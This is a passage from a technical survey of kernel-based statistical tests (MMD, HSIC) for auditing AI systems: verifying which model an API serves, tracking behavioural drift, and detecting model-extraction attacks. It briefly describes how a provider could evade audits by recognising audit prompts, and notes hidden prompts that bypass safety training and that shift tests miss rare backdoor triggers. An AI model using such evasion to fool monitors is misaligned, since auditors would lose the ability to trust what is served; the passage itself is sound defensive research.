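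To find border inputs, the auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get different answers. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a baseline. A later check samples five border inputs three times each and measures how much the answers have shifted from the baseline.

On a benchmark of altered models, border-input tracking scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The next best text-only method, the Hamming test at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88, which is the basis for the claim that border-input tracking costs a thirtieth as much. In a separate survey of 131 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78%. The method fails when an API hides the first tokens the model generates, as some APIs for reasoning models do.

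Border-input tracking shows whether an endpoint has changed since the baseline, but not whether it served the advertised model to begin with. Single tokens can also help check this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that language models asked to pick a random number or flip a coin give some answers more often than others, with biases that differ from model to model.

### Comparing choices of tools

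Language models that work as agents call tools, such as a calendar or an email program, and some APIs return only the tool call, with no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these calls to identify the model. Each of its 20 tasks offers several tools that do the same job. To schedule a meeting, for example, the model can choose "create_event", "schedule_meeting" or other tools with identical descriptions. The auditor runs each task 50 times on the API and 50 times on a reference, shuffling the order of the tools each time.

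AgentProv applies MMD with the equality kernel, which equals 1 if two runs involve the same task and the same choice, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the Hamming kernel, this kernel is characteristic. Exact matches are common because each task has only four to six possible outcomes. A permutation test shuffles the runs within each task.

The method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models, as did the Hamming and rank-based tests. AgentProv differed in how it responded to hidden system prompts, which are instructions that a provider adds to every request. Wang and colleagues added such prompts to five small models without changing their weights and counted how many each test rejected:

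| Added system prompt | Hamming test | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Counting every rejection as a false alarm gives rates of 67% for the Hamming test, 53% for the rank-based test and 7% for AgentProv. With only 15 trials per test, these rates are rough. A longer prompt from an agent framework caused AgentProv to give wrong results on two of six models. AgentProv can also miss real changes to the weights. It accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both text tests rejected.

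AgentProv needs a trusted reference and an endpoint that supports tool calls, but not the model's weights. An auditor checking a reseller of a closed model can use the developer's official API as the reference. A full audit takes 1,000 queries and typically costs less than a dollar.

### What a rejection establishes

A rejection is evidence that the API's replies to the tested prompts differ from the reference's by more than chance would explain, but it does not establish why. Zhu and colleagues count it as a success when their test detects a hidden system prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training, while Wang and colleagues count it as an error when the same test detects a harmless system prompt. Both system prompts change the replies but leave the weights unchanged. Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis concerns the replies, so rejecting it is correct in both cases. The rejection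 becomes a false alarm only if the auditor concludes that the provider replaced the model.

An auditor can sometimes rule out a hidden prompt by comparing the number of input tokens the API reports with their own count. Wang and colleagues found extra tokens at five of the nine endpoints they audited. Gao and colleagues made a similar check in 2024 and found matching counts, so hidden prompts are an unlikely explanation for their 11 failures.

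Infrastructure can also alter replies. Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of graphics processor. At a nominal level of 5%, the Hamming test detected a difference between the processors 8–14% of the time, and the rank-based test 6–9% of the time. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses endpoints whose behaviour changes while the provider considers the model unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause, because it can make research impossible to reproduce.

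Before accusing a provider of substitution, an auditor needs a null hypothesis that covers every acceptable way of serving the model. Gao and colleagues' rule covers two levels of precision, and an auditor could add references with different hardware or system prompts. Each addition makes false accusations less likely but real substitutions easier to miss. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test around this broader null hypothesis, and it met their false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tried.

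A dishonest provider might also recognise the audit's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Using ordinary user prompts and keeping some prompts private make this harder. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) allows for a provider that recognises some of the prompts. It tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values in a way that preserves strong evidence from only a few prompts.

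Even when the statistical evidence of a change is strong, confirming the cause usually requires information from the provider. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints over about four months. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them said that it changed its systems regularly. Border-input tracking later flagged eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog explained one of these cases. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

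## Detecting change in inputs and behaviour after deployment

A company that runs its own model can use two-sample tests to detect changes in the model's behaviour or in the inputs people send. It keeps a reference sample from a period when the model worked well and computes the MMD between that sample and recent data. It can use a permutation test or past comparisons to decide how large an MMD should raise an alarm.

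### Turning inputs into vectors

Operators usually pass images and text through a neural network first and apply the kernel to the resulting vectors. MMD can then detect only changes that alter the distribution of those vectors. Suppose a lender's applicants become younger, but the model's scores keep the same distribution. MMD on the application forms can detect the change, while MMD on the scores is zero under every kernel.

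In *Failing Loudly*, a benchmark that later studies have built on, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested how much the choice of vectors matters. They altered test images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool a classifier. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The windows held between 10 and 10,000 images, but they stopped at 1,000 for MMD because of the computation it requires.

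They compared MMD with a simpler method that runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each coordinate of the vectors. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To allow for the number of tests, they divided the 5% level by the number of coordinates. The table gives the share of shifts that each combination detected:

| Vectors | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
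|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's class probabilities | Separate tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | Separate tests | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels | Separate tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | – |

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector, in this case 32 numbers. MMD worked best on vectors from an autoencoder with random weights, but separate tests on the classifier's outputs did best overall.

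The bandwidth may explain why MMD did poorly on those outputs. A trained classifier gives most images a probability near 1 for one class, so its outputs for two images from different classes are about √2 apart. The median rule sets the bandwidth from such distances, and a drop in confidence from 0.999 to 0.98 is tiny compared with them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect such a drop if it affects many images.

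### Deciding when to retrain a malware classifier

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used drift alarms to decide when to retrain a classifier. They took 23,190 samples of Android malware from five families, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50. They trained four types of classifier to tell one family from another, for all 20 ordered pairs of families.

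MMD compared each batch with the one before it, using 470 numerical features of each program. One rival method, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around one batch and raises an alarm when the ratio of samples outside to inside changes. Another groups the samples with k-means clustering and raises an alarm when the quality of the clusters changes. The results for a neural-network classifier were:

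| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | 69% |
| After a k-means alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| After a one-class SVM alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | 0% |

Across all four classifiers, MMD and the one-class SVM saved almost the same amount of retraining, but the SVM gave higher accuracy and ran much faster. Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that MMD responds to changes that do not matter to the classifier.

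The comparison favoured the SVM in other ways. The researchers chose each method's settings using the same accuracy results they reported, and they tried 540 settings for the SVM but only 100 for MMD. The SVM kept its boundary until it raised an alarm, whereas MMD always used the previous batch as its reference. With this rule, MMD can miss a slow drift because each step is small, so part of the difference in results may come from the choice of reference.

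The study does not measure false alarms. MMD could flag a batch only if the p-value was 0.1 or lower, so chance alone should account for flags on at most about one batch in ten. MMD flagged about three in ten, so most of its alarms probably reflected real differences between batches.

It is less clear that the timing of the alarms mattered, because the researchers did not try retraining on every third batch regardless of drift. They also tuned each new classifier on the test samples from its own batch. This inflates the measured benefit of retraining, because a classifier that is never retrained gets this advantage only on the first batch.

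### Spotting attempts to copy a language model

Someone can copy a language model by sending it many queries and training another model on the replies. Each query may look ordinary, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) proposes looking for a change in the whole stream. The detector turns each query into a vector with a sentence encoder, then scores each window of 1,500 queries by its average squared MMD from 20 random batches of past normal queries. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the squared MMD values from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of normal batches, so the operator needs no examples of attacks.

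They tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. In some windows, normal queries diluted the attack:

| Method | False alarms | Detected, 5% attack queries | Detected, 10% | Detected, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% |

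The Mahalanobis method averages each query's distance from the centre of normal traffic, scaled by how much normal traffic varies in each direction. SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries, and PRADA examines distances between nearest neighbours.

MMD's false-alarm rate is far below the intended 5% because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while the score averages 20 comparisons and is less noisy. With one reference batch, the rate was 5.3%. The Mahalanobis rate is 14.2% overall but varies widely between datasets. For medical queries, for example, the method flagged every normal window in one of three random splits of the data and none in the other two.

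Where both methods had few false alarms, the simpler one, Mahalanobis distance, sometimes detected far more of the windows containing attack queries. When the normal traffic was news articles and 5% of queries came from an attacker, it detected 98.7% of windows and MMD detected 28.0%, with false-alarm rates of 0.7% and zero respectively. Results for a hate-speech dataset were similar. The scaling in Mahalanobis distance may help here because it gives more weight to directions in which normal queries hardly vary. But averaging distances from a centre can miss attack queries that lie at a typical distance in an unusual direction. On one language-inference dataset with 10% attack queries, MMD detected every window and Mahalanobis distance detected 21.3%.

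Dilution weakens MMD in a predictable way. If a share ρ of the window comes from an attacker, the window's mean embedding moves only a fraction ρ of the way towards that of the attack, so

MMD²(window, normal) = ρ² · MMD²(attack, normal)

The squared MMD is proportional to the square of the attacker's share of queries, so at a 5% share it is 1/400 of its value for a pure attack. Random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the window, so detecting an attacker with half the share takes about four times as many queries. On five of the combinations, the detection rate at a 10% share rose from 4.8% with windows of 100 queries to 93.6% with windows of 1,500.

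The method also depends on clean reference data. When Liu and colleagues made 5% of the reference queries attack queries, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows but only 0.3% of windows containing 5% attack queries, because those windows matched the reference. Even with a clean reference, false alarms may be more common in real use than reported. The normal test windows came from the same datasets as the reference, whereas real users' questions change with the news and the time of day.

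### Testing repeatedly

A monitor tests repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. Fifty independent tests at the 5% level have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.3% per window, a service that fills 1,000 windows a day would get about three false alarms daily.

Tests by betting, which He and Sutherland applied to conditional independence, control the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose an auditor sends each prompt to an old and a new version of a model and checks whether the replies are toxic. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets half of the current total on each prompt. The money grows by 50% if only the new version's reply is toxic, halves if only the old version's is, and otherwise stays the same. If each version independently gives a toxic reply 10% of the time, a gain and a loss each have probability 0.09, so the expected change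 is zero.

More generally, the auditor can choose any bet that is fair when the two distributions are equal, as long as they choose it before seeing the next replies. If the distributions are equal, the auditor's chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α by Ville's inequality, so a test at the 5% level reports a change when the auditor reaches 20 units.

If the new version gives toxic replies 20% of the time, it has an 18% chance of being the only version to give a toxic reply to a prompt, and the old version has an 8% chance. The auditor's money then typically grows by about 1.8% per prompt and reaches 20 units after roughly 170 prompts. But an auditor who staked 90% each time would usually go broke, because one loss would wipe out several wins.

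*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network to choose the bets. An automatic scorer rates each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity or another behaviour, and the network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the next batch. To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. For one of the models, Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of replies came from the same model.

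Richter and colleagues also compared their method with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch. Across the three models, the repeated test gave four false alarms in 72 runs and their method gave one. These counts are too small to show the increase in false alarms that theory predicts from repeated testing.

Shekhar and Ramdas also developed a betting version of MMD. Each bet uses the witness function, estimated from past data, which indicates where the two distributions differ. The payoff for each new pair is the function's value at one item minus its value at the other. *From Approachability Residuals to Anytime-Valid Evidence* (2026) shows that, with suitable scaling, the average payoff is half the MMD between the two samples, minus a penalty for learning the function along the way.

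In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) improve how this test sizes its bets. A common rule picks the bet that would have earned the most so far, but this gives full weight to early rounds, when the estimate of the witness function was still poor. Their rule leaves out each past pair in turn, estimates the function from the others and calculates the payoff on the omitted pair. It then chooses the bet that would make the money grow fastest on these payoffs, and bets less when the estimate is uncertain. They found that this gave more power than earlier betting rules on a range of problems.

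Their rule assumes that the data are independent draws from distributions that do not change during the test, but users' inputs often change. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) instead uses a conditional version of MMD to test whether two systems have the same distribution of outputs for each input. This test stays valid if the mix of inputs changes. A company could use it to compare a candidate model with the current one by running both on the same live traffic, without showing users the candidate's answers.

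### Allowing small changes

With enough data, a test of exact equality can detect changes too small for anyone to care about. Richter and colleagues therefore added a tolerance ε. They measure the distance between two score distributions as the largest difference in average that an allowed network φ can produce, and they raise an alarm only if there is evidence that this distance exceeds ε. For each prompt, they multiply the auditor's money by

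[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / exp(ε)

If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). The auditor therefore cannot expect to make money, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

The tolerance reduces the test's power more than the theory of Richter and colleagues implies. They state that the money can grow whenever the distance exceeds ε. In the toxicity example, φ can range from almost −1/2 to almost 1/2, so the distance is close to 0.1, but even the best bet makes the money grow by only about 2% per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.05, the money shrinks in the long run, and the test will probably miss the change however long it runs.

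Choosing ε also means judging which changes matter. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to the distance between Llama 3 with its usual sampling settings and Llama 3 with different ones. The test then detected a change in toxicity in all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic version had been trained on tasks including describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

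In a translation experiment, the tolerance was the distance between a model's scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the examples raised the average score from 0.079 to 0.121, which made the tolerance large. The test then found no difference between Llama 3 without examples and another model that scored 0.123.

### Whether a shift does harm

Some shifts are easy to detect but harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests detected the shift, but accuracy did not fall. They also found a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further right, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the researchers judged the difference harmless.

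Harmful shifts can be much harder to detect. With 1,000 images, MMD on autoencoder vectors detected only 40% of the shifts made of images altered to fool a classifier, while separate tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83%. A shift that affects few inputs is also hard to detect, even if the model gets all of those inputs wrong. If a new kind of input makes up 2% of traffic, the squared MMD is 1/2,500 of what it would be if that kind made up all traffic. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a rare trigger.

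Some harmful changes do not affect the inputs. If a recession makes borrowers with the same incomes and debts more likely to default, a lender's predictions get worse, but MMD on the applications stays at zero.

The size of a shift is only a rough guide to the loss of accuracy, as Gao and colleagues' results on coding problems showed. To find out whether a shift has reduced accuracy, the operator usually needs correct labels for some of the new inputs. Rabanser and colleagues propose training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then labelling the inputs it most confidently calls new and checking the model's accuracy on those. They report that this requires labels for between one in a hundred and one in a thousand inputs. But these inputs are the least typical of the old data, so the check may exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy.

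Labelling a random sample avoids that bias. If accuracy has fallen from a known 95% to 90%, labelling about 150 randomly chosen inputs gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Zheng and Zhang's method can also test whether a model's predicted probabilities remain accurate as true labels arrive. For each input, the operator draws a label at random from the predicted probabilities and compares it with the true label. In the recession example, the true labels would include more defaults than the drawn ones, even though the applications had not changed.

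## How many samples an audit needs

An operator who wants to detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% can calculate how many labels to collect, because the random error of a proportion follows a simple formula. Auditors can make a similar calculation for MMD and HSIC, but this one is more complicated because the random error of these statistics is much smaller when there is nothing to detect.

### What determines power

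Suppose an auditor draws n items from each of two distributions and computes the unbiased estimate of squared MMD, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself. The average feature vector of each sample has a random error of order 1/√n. If the distributions are equal, the distance between the two averages comes entirely from these errors, so the squared distance fluctuates at order 1/n. If the true distance is a nonzero D, an error e changes the squared distance by about 2De, so the estimate fluctuates at order 1/√n. *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*, by Zhang, Filippi and colleagues, gives the same two rates for HSIC.

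A test therefore raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds c/n, where c depends on the level and on the data. As Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025) explain in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the exact value of c depends on the unknown distribution, so auditors usually find the threshold by shuffling. When the distributions differ, let σ₁/√n be the standard deviation of the estimate. In a large sample the estimate is roughly normal, so

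power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD²/σ₁ − c/(√n · σ₁) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The quantity √n · MMD²/σ₁ is the true squared difference in units of random error, and it grows with the sample. The quantity c/(√n · σ₁) is the alarm threshold in the same units, and it shrinks.

If a model accepts 70% of one group and 50% of another, the equality kernel gives an MMD² of 0.08, with σ₁ about 0.54 and c about 2.7 at the 5% level. With 100 people per group, the formula gives a power of Φ(1.47 − 0.50), or 83%. Power reaches 50% when n equals c/MMD², which is 34 people per group here. The approximation is poor in small samples. With 25 people per group, the formula gives a power of 39%, while the standard calculation for comparing two proportions gives 30%.

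Enlarging only one of the two samples has limited value. Even with an unlimited supply of reference completions, an auditor still needs about half as many API completions as with equal samples. Any further increase in power has to come from more API completions.

### Changes that affect only some outputs

If a provider sends only a share q of requests to a different model, squared MMD falls to q² times its full value, as it did for diluted extraction attacks. σ₁ also shrinks in proportion to q, because an error e in the distance D changes D² by about 2De, and D is now smaller. In the power formula, q and n therefore appear only in the combination q√n, so the sample must grow by a factor of about 1/q², which is 25 at q = 0.2 and 400 at q = 0.05. If σ₁ stayed fixed, the factor would be 1/q⁴, because the estimate fluctuates at order 1/√n.

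Suppose that, in the acceptance example, the 70% rate applies to only a fifth of the first group, and the model accepts 50% of everyone else. The groups' acceptance rates are then 54% and 50%. With 2,500 people per group, the test has a power of 81%, close to the 83% it had before with 100 per group.

Physicists who search for new particles face the same problem. In *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2025) compared simulated collisions that followed the standard theory with mixtures in which 20% or 5% of the events came from a new process. Their main comparisons used 40,000 events for the 20% mixture and 24,000 for the 5% mixture.

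An auditor who can guess where a change is concentrated can use far fewer samples. If a new version behaves differently only on medical questions, and these make up a fifth of traffic, 100 medical questions are as informative as 2,500 random ones.

### High-dimensional data

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, challenged the belief that kernel tests work equally well in any number of dimensions. They traced this belief partly to confusion between estimating MMD and testing whether it is zero. The estimation error does not grow with dimension, but the true MMD can shrink towards zero and become too small to distinguish from that error.

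Simulation design also contributed. Suppose the means of two Gaussian distributions differ by 1 in a single coordinate. Adding coordinates with the same distribution on both sides adds no evidence. If the means instead differ by 1 in every coordinate, each added coordinate makes the problem easier. Gretton and colleagues used the easier design in 2012 and found that power declined very slowly with dimension. For a fair comparison, Reddi and colleagues propose holding constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence per observation. Under that rule, the power of MMD fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. Distance correlation also lost power when they held mutual information constant.

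For Gaussians with unit variance whose means differ by 1 in one coordinate, their analysis gives

MMD² ≈ 1 / [e(d + 2)]

where d is the number of dimensions and the bandwidth is √d, roughly what the median rule chooses. Going from 10 to 1,000 dimensions reduces squared MMD by a factor of more than 80. The chance fluctuations of the estimate also shrink, by a factor of about ten, so the auditor needs roughly nine times as many samples. With a much smaller bandwidth, squared MMD falls exponentially with dimension.

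Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that when two high-dimensional distributions differ in their means, MMD with a Gaussian kernel has the same power as tests designed only to detect that difference.

### The smallest difference any test can detect

Statisticians describe the difficulty of a testing problem by its minimax rate. This is the smallest separation, as a function of sample size, at which some test can reliably tell apart every pair of distributions in a given class. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, 2026) reviews the rates for two measures of separation.

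When the difference between distributions is measured by MMD itself, the smallest detectable difference shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the total number of items, and the ordinary MMD test achieves this rate. Detecting an MMD half as large therefore takes four times as much data, whatever the number of dimensions. The test can still lose power in higher dimensions, as Reddi and colleagues found, because the same underlying change can produce a smaller MMD.

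When the measure is the integrated squared difference between the two densities, the smallest value a test can detect shrinks at best as N^(−4s/(4s + d)), where N is the sample size, d is the dimension and s describes how smooth the difference is. With s = 2, halving the detectable squared difference takes 2.4 times the data in two dimensions, 11 times in 20 and 2⁶⁵ times in 512. The MMD test with a fixed kernel does not achieve this rate, because it gives little weight to differences that oscillate rapidly. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur show that shrinking the bandwidth as the sample grows, or reweighting the kernel's features, can achieve it.

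Rates like these would rule out most audits of neural representations if activations filled the whole space. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, Cheng and Xie (2021) study data on or near a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. They prove that MMD is powerful once the squared difference between the densities exceeds the order of n^(−2β/(d + 4β)), where β, at most 2, measures smoothness and d is now the dimension of the surface. The exponent is half the minimax one, so the guarantee is weaker, but it does not depend on the number of coordinates.

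A layer's activations usually have far fewer effective dimensions than the layer has neurons, so audits of representations may need fewer samples. However, an auditor cannot assume that a particular change lies along the directions in which activations vary most. In the earlier layer with an experience neuron and a group neuron, for example, most of the variance came from experience.

### Faster approximations

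Exact MMD and HSIC generally compare every pair of items, so computation grows as n², and for conditional tests such as CONDOR it grows as n³. This hardly matters for an API audit with a few hundred completions, where the main cost is the queries. With the equality or Hamming kernel, the auditor can avoid comparing pairs, because squared MMD is a sum of squared differences between two sets of frequencies, which the auditor can count in one pass over the data. Speed matters more for audits of representations, where a developer can easily record millions of activations.

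Block tests divide the data into blocks, compute the statistic within each block and average the results. Leaving out comparisons between blocks reduces statistical power. With blocks of fixed size, computation grows only in proportion to the sample size n.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a short list of explicit features. A Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over random frequencies ω from a normal distribution, and each frequency provides two features, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). With R frequencies, MMD becomes the distance between two averages of 2R numbers, and the work grows with nR. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, measured the time to compute each statistic once:

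| Method | Sample size 1,000 | Sample size 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact MMD | 0.19 s | 13.2 s |
| 1,000 random frequencies | 0.025 s | 0.19 s |
| 200 random frequencies | 0.005 s | 0.037 s |
| Blocks of size √n | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
| Linear-time MMD | 0.0002 s | 0.0015 s |

In simulations, 200 frequencies matched the power of exact MMD except on high-dimensional Gaussians, which needed 1,000. Even ten frequencies gave more power than the block and linear-time tests on one- and two-dimensional problems.

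The number of frequencies has to grow with the sample size n. Choi and Kim prove that for any fixed number, there are pairs of different distributions on which the test's power stays close to its significance level, however much data the auditor collects. If the number grows without limit, however slowly, power against any fixed difference tends to 1. About n^(2d/(4s + d)) frequencies are enough to keep the minimax rate for densities of smoothness s in d dimensions. With that many, the total computation grows more slowly than n^2 only if s exceeds d/4, which for s = 2 means fewer than eight dimensions.

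The Nyström method describes each item by its similarity to a small set of landmark items from the data. Unlike random Fourier features, it works for kernels on text or graphs. Chatalic and colleagues combined it with a permutation test that processes all the shuffles in one pass over the data. Their test had about the same power as random Fourier features at the same computing time, and no visible loss of power compared with exact MMD at sample sizes where they could run both. It also outperformed a method that replaces each sample with a smaller representative subset. *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests* (2026) reports a similar reduction in computation for a related statistic, which compares a sample with a known distribution. The computation grows less than quadratically with the sample size n if the number of landmarks grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and under suitable conditions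 the test detects differences as small as the exact version does.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three approaches for HSIC on a weak nonlinear dependence. Random Fourier features (200 frequencies) had the most power for a given sample size, followed by the Nyström method (200 landmarks) and then blocks of 200. The order was the same for a given computing time.

Another way to save time is to avoid shuffling. The martingale MMD of Chatterjee and Ramdas still takes quadratic time, but it computes the statistic only once and loses little power. *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* extends the idea to HSIC and reports tests 25 to 60 times faster than 200 shuffles, with similar power. But the threshold, which comes from the normal distribution, can fail in high dimensions. With 500-dimensional vectors, the test at the 5% level gave false alarms 36% of the time with 500 pairs and still 7%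 of the time with 16,000. The paper's rule of thumb is to keep the dimension at or below about n^0.875, where n is the number of pairs. A representation with 8,192 coordinates would need about 30,000 pairs.

### Reporting that a test found nothing

A non-significant result is evidence against only the differences that the test would probably have detected. With 93 people per group, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 50%, but only about a 10% chance of detecting one between 55% and 50%. Detecting the smaller difference with 80% power takes about 1,560 people per group. An auditor who finds no dependence should therefore report the smallest difference the test could have detected, and with what power.

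The better way to check whether a sample is large enough is to make a known change and run the whole audit on it repeatedly, counting how often the audit detects the change, as Gao and colleagues did with quantized models. This detection rate is also more informative to readers than a value of MMD, which few people can interpret. Theory rarely gives the required sample size. Chatalic and colleagues prove that their test reaches a chosen power once squared MMD exceeds a constant divided by the size of the smaller sample, but they do not give the constant's value. Calculating power from the observed MMD does not help either, because the result mostly repeats the p-value.

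### Testing many attributes or layers

An auditor who tests five attributes in each of 80 layers runs 400 tests. At the 5% level, about 20 will raise false alarms if no layer contains information about any attribute. Reporting only the smallest p-value and its layer hides this problem.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.000125 per test. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are related. With the correction, detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 50% with 80% power requires about 260 people per group instead of 93. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) uses the same correction to run a test for every possible intrinsic dimension of the data, and shows that this does not slow the rate at which the detectable difference shrinks as the sample grows.

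The correction also requires more shuffles. With 200 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so no result could pass a correction for more than ten tests. Passing at 0.000125 takes at least 7,999 shuffles. A threshold based on a normal approximation avoids the extra shuffles, but the approximation must be accurate far into the tail, where small errors matter most.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do for neighbouring layers that carry similar information. The auditor can instead apply the same shuffle of the attribute to every layer, record the largest statistic across the layers, and repeat with new shuffles. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for every layer. Gröger and colleagues used this approach for the best match between two networks' layers. For HSIC, the auditor should first standardise each layer's statistic, because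 otherwise the layers with the largest raw values would determine the threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often more suitable for preliminary screening. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results, which allows some errors in exchange for more power. Repeated tests of the same system over time need the betting methods instead.

### The audits compared

The published audits differ widely in what they count as a sample and what they measure. Only the API and monitoring studies report power, which is how often a test detects a known change. The F1 score for unlearning and the ranking score for hallucinations are not estimates of power, because they also depend on how often the method is wrong about unchanged or correct cases.

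Most of the computation in the unlearning audit is probably avoidable. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* says it scales with the number of repetitions times the squared sample size times the dimension. Reordering one half of the sample between repetitions only rearranges that half's Gram matrix, so an auditor could compute each half's matrix once and reuse it. With 200 reorderings and 8,192 dimensions, this would reduce the computation almost 200-fold.

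| Audit | Sample | Dimension | Cost | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, CONDOR | 1,000 people in simulations | 5–10 task features, 2–5 attributes | n³ for each of 1,000 simulated scores | p-values only |
| Image patches, HSIC | 764 masks | 49 patches | About 1 second per image | No significance test |
| Vision and language models, CKA | 1,024 captioned pictures | Width of each layer | n² per pair of layers and shuffle | Power not measured |
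| Unlearning, HSIC | 400 images | 512 or 8,192 activations | n² × dimension × 200 reorderings | F1 of 0.87 |
| Hallucination, HIDE | At most 20 token pairs | Width of the hidden state | One generated answer | Ranking score of 64–79% |
| API, Hamming test | 250 completions from each source | Up to 50 tokens | Less than $1 | Median power of 77% |
| Image shift, MMD | 1,000 images | 32 autoencoder outputs | n² | 61% of shifts |
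| Model extraction, MMD | 1,500 queries per window | Sentence vectors | 20 comparisons per window | 94% of windows with 10% attack queries |

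## How the choice of kernel changes the verdict

Two auditors with the same data and significance level can reach opposite verdicts if they use different kernels, because the kernel determines which differences count and by how much. A sample-size calculation assumes the kernel has already been chosen.

The lender that accepts only middle-aged applicants is a simple example. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, for young, middle-aged and old applicants, and let Y = X², so that Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. Age determines the decision completely. HSIC with linear kernels is nevertheless zero, because the covariance E[X³] − E[X]·E[X²] vanishes when X is symmetric around zero. With equality kernels, HSIC adds up the squares of the differences in this table, each a joint probability minus the product of the marginals:

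| | X = −1 | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 | 0 − 2/9 = −2/9 | 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 |
| Y = 0 | 0 − 1/9 = −1/9 | 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 | 0 − 1/9 = −1/9 |

Four cells contribute 1/81 each and two contribute 4/81 each, so HSIC is 12/81 = 4/27. The refusals of young and old applicants don't cancel out as they do under the linear kernel, because the equality kernel treats the two groups as different rather than as opposites.

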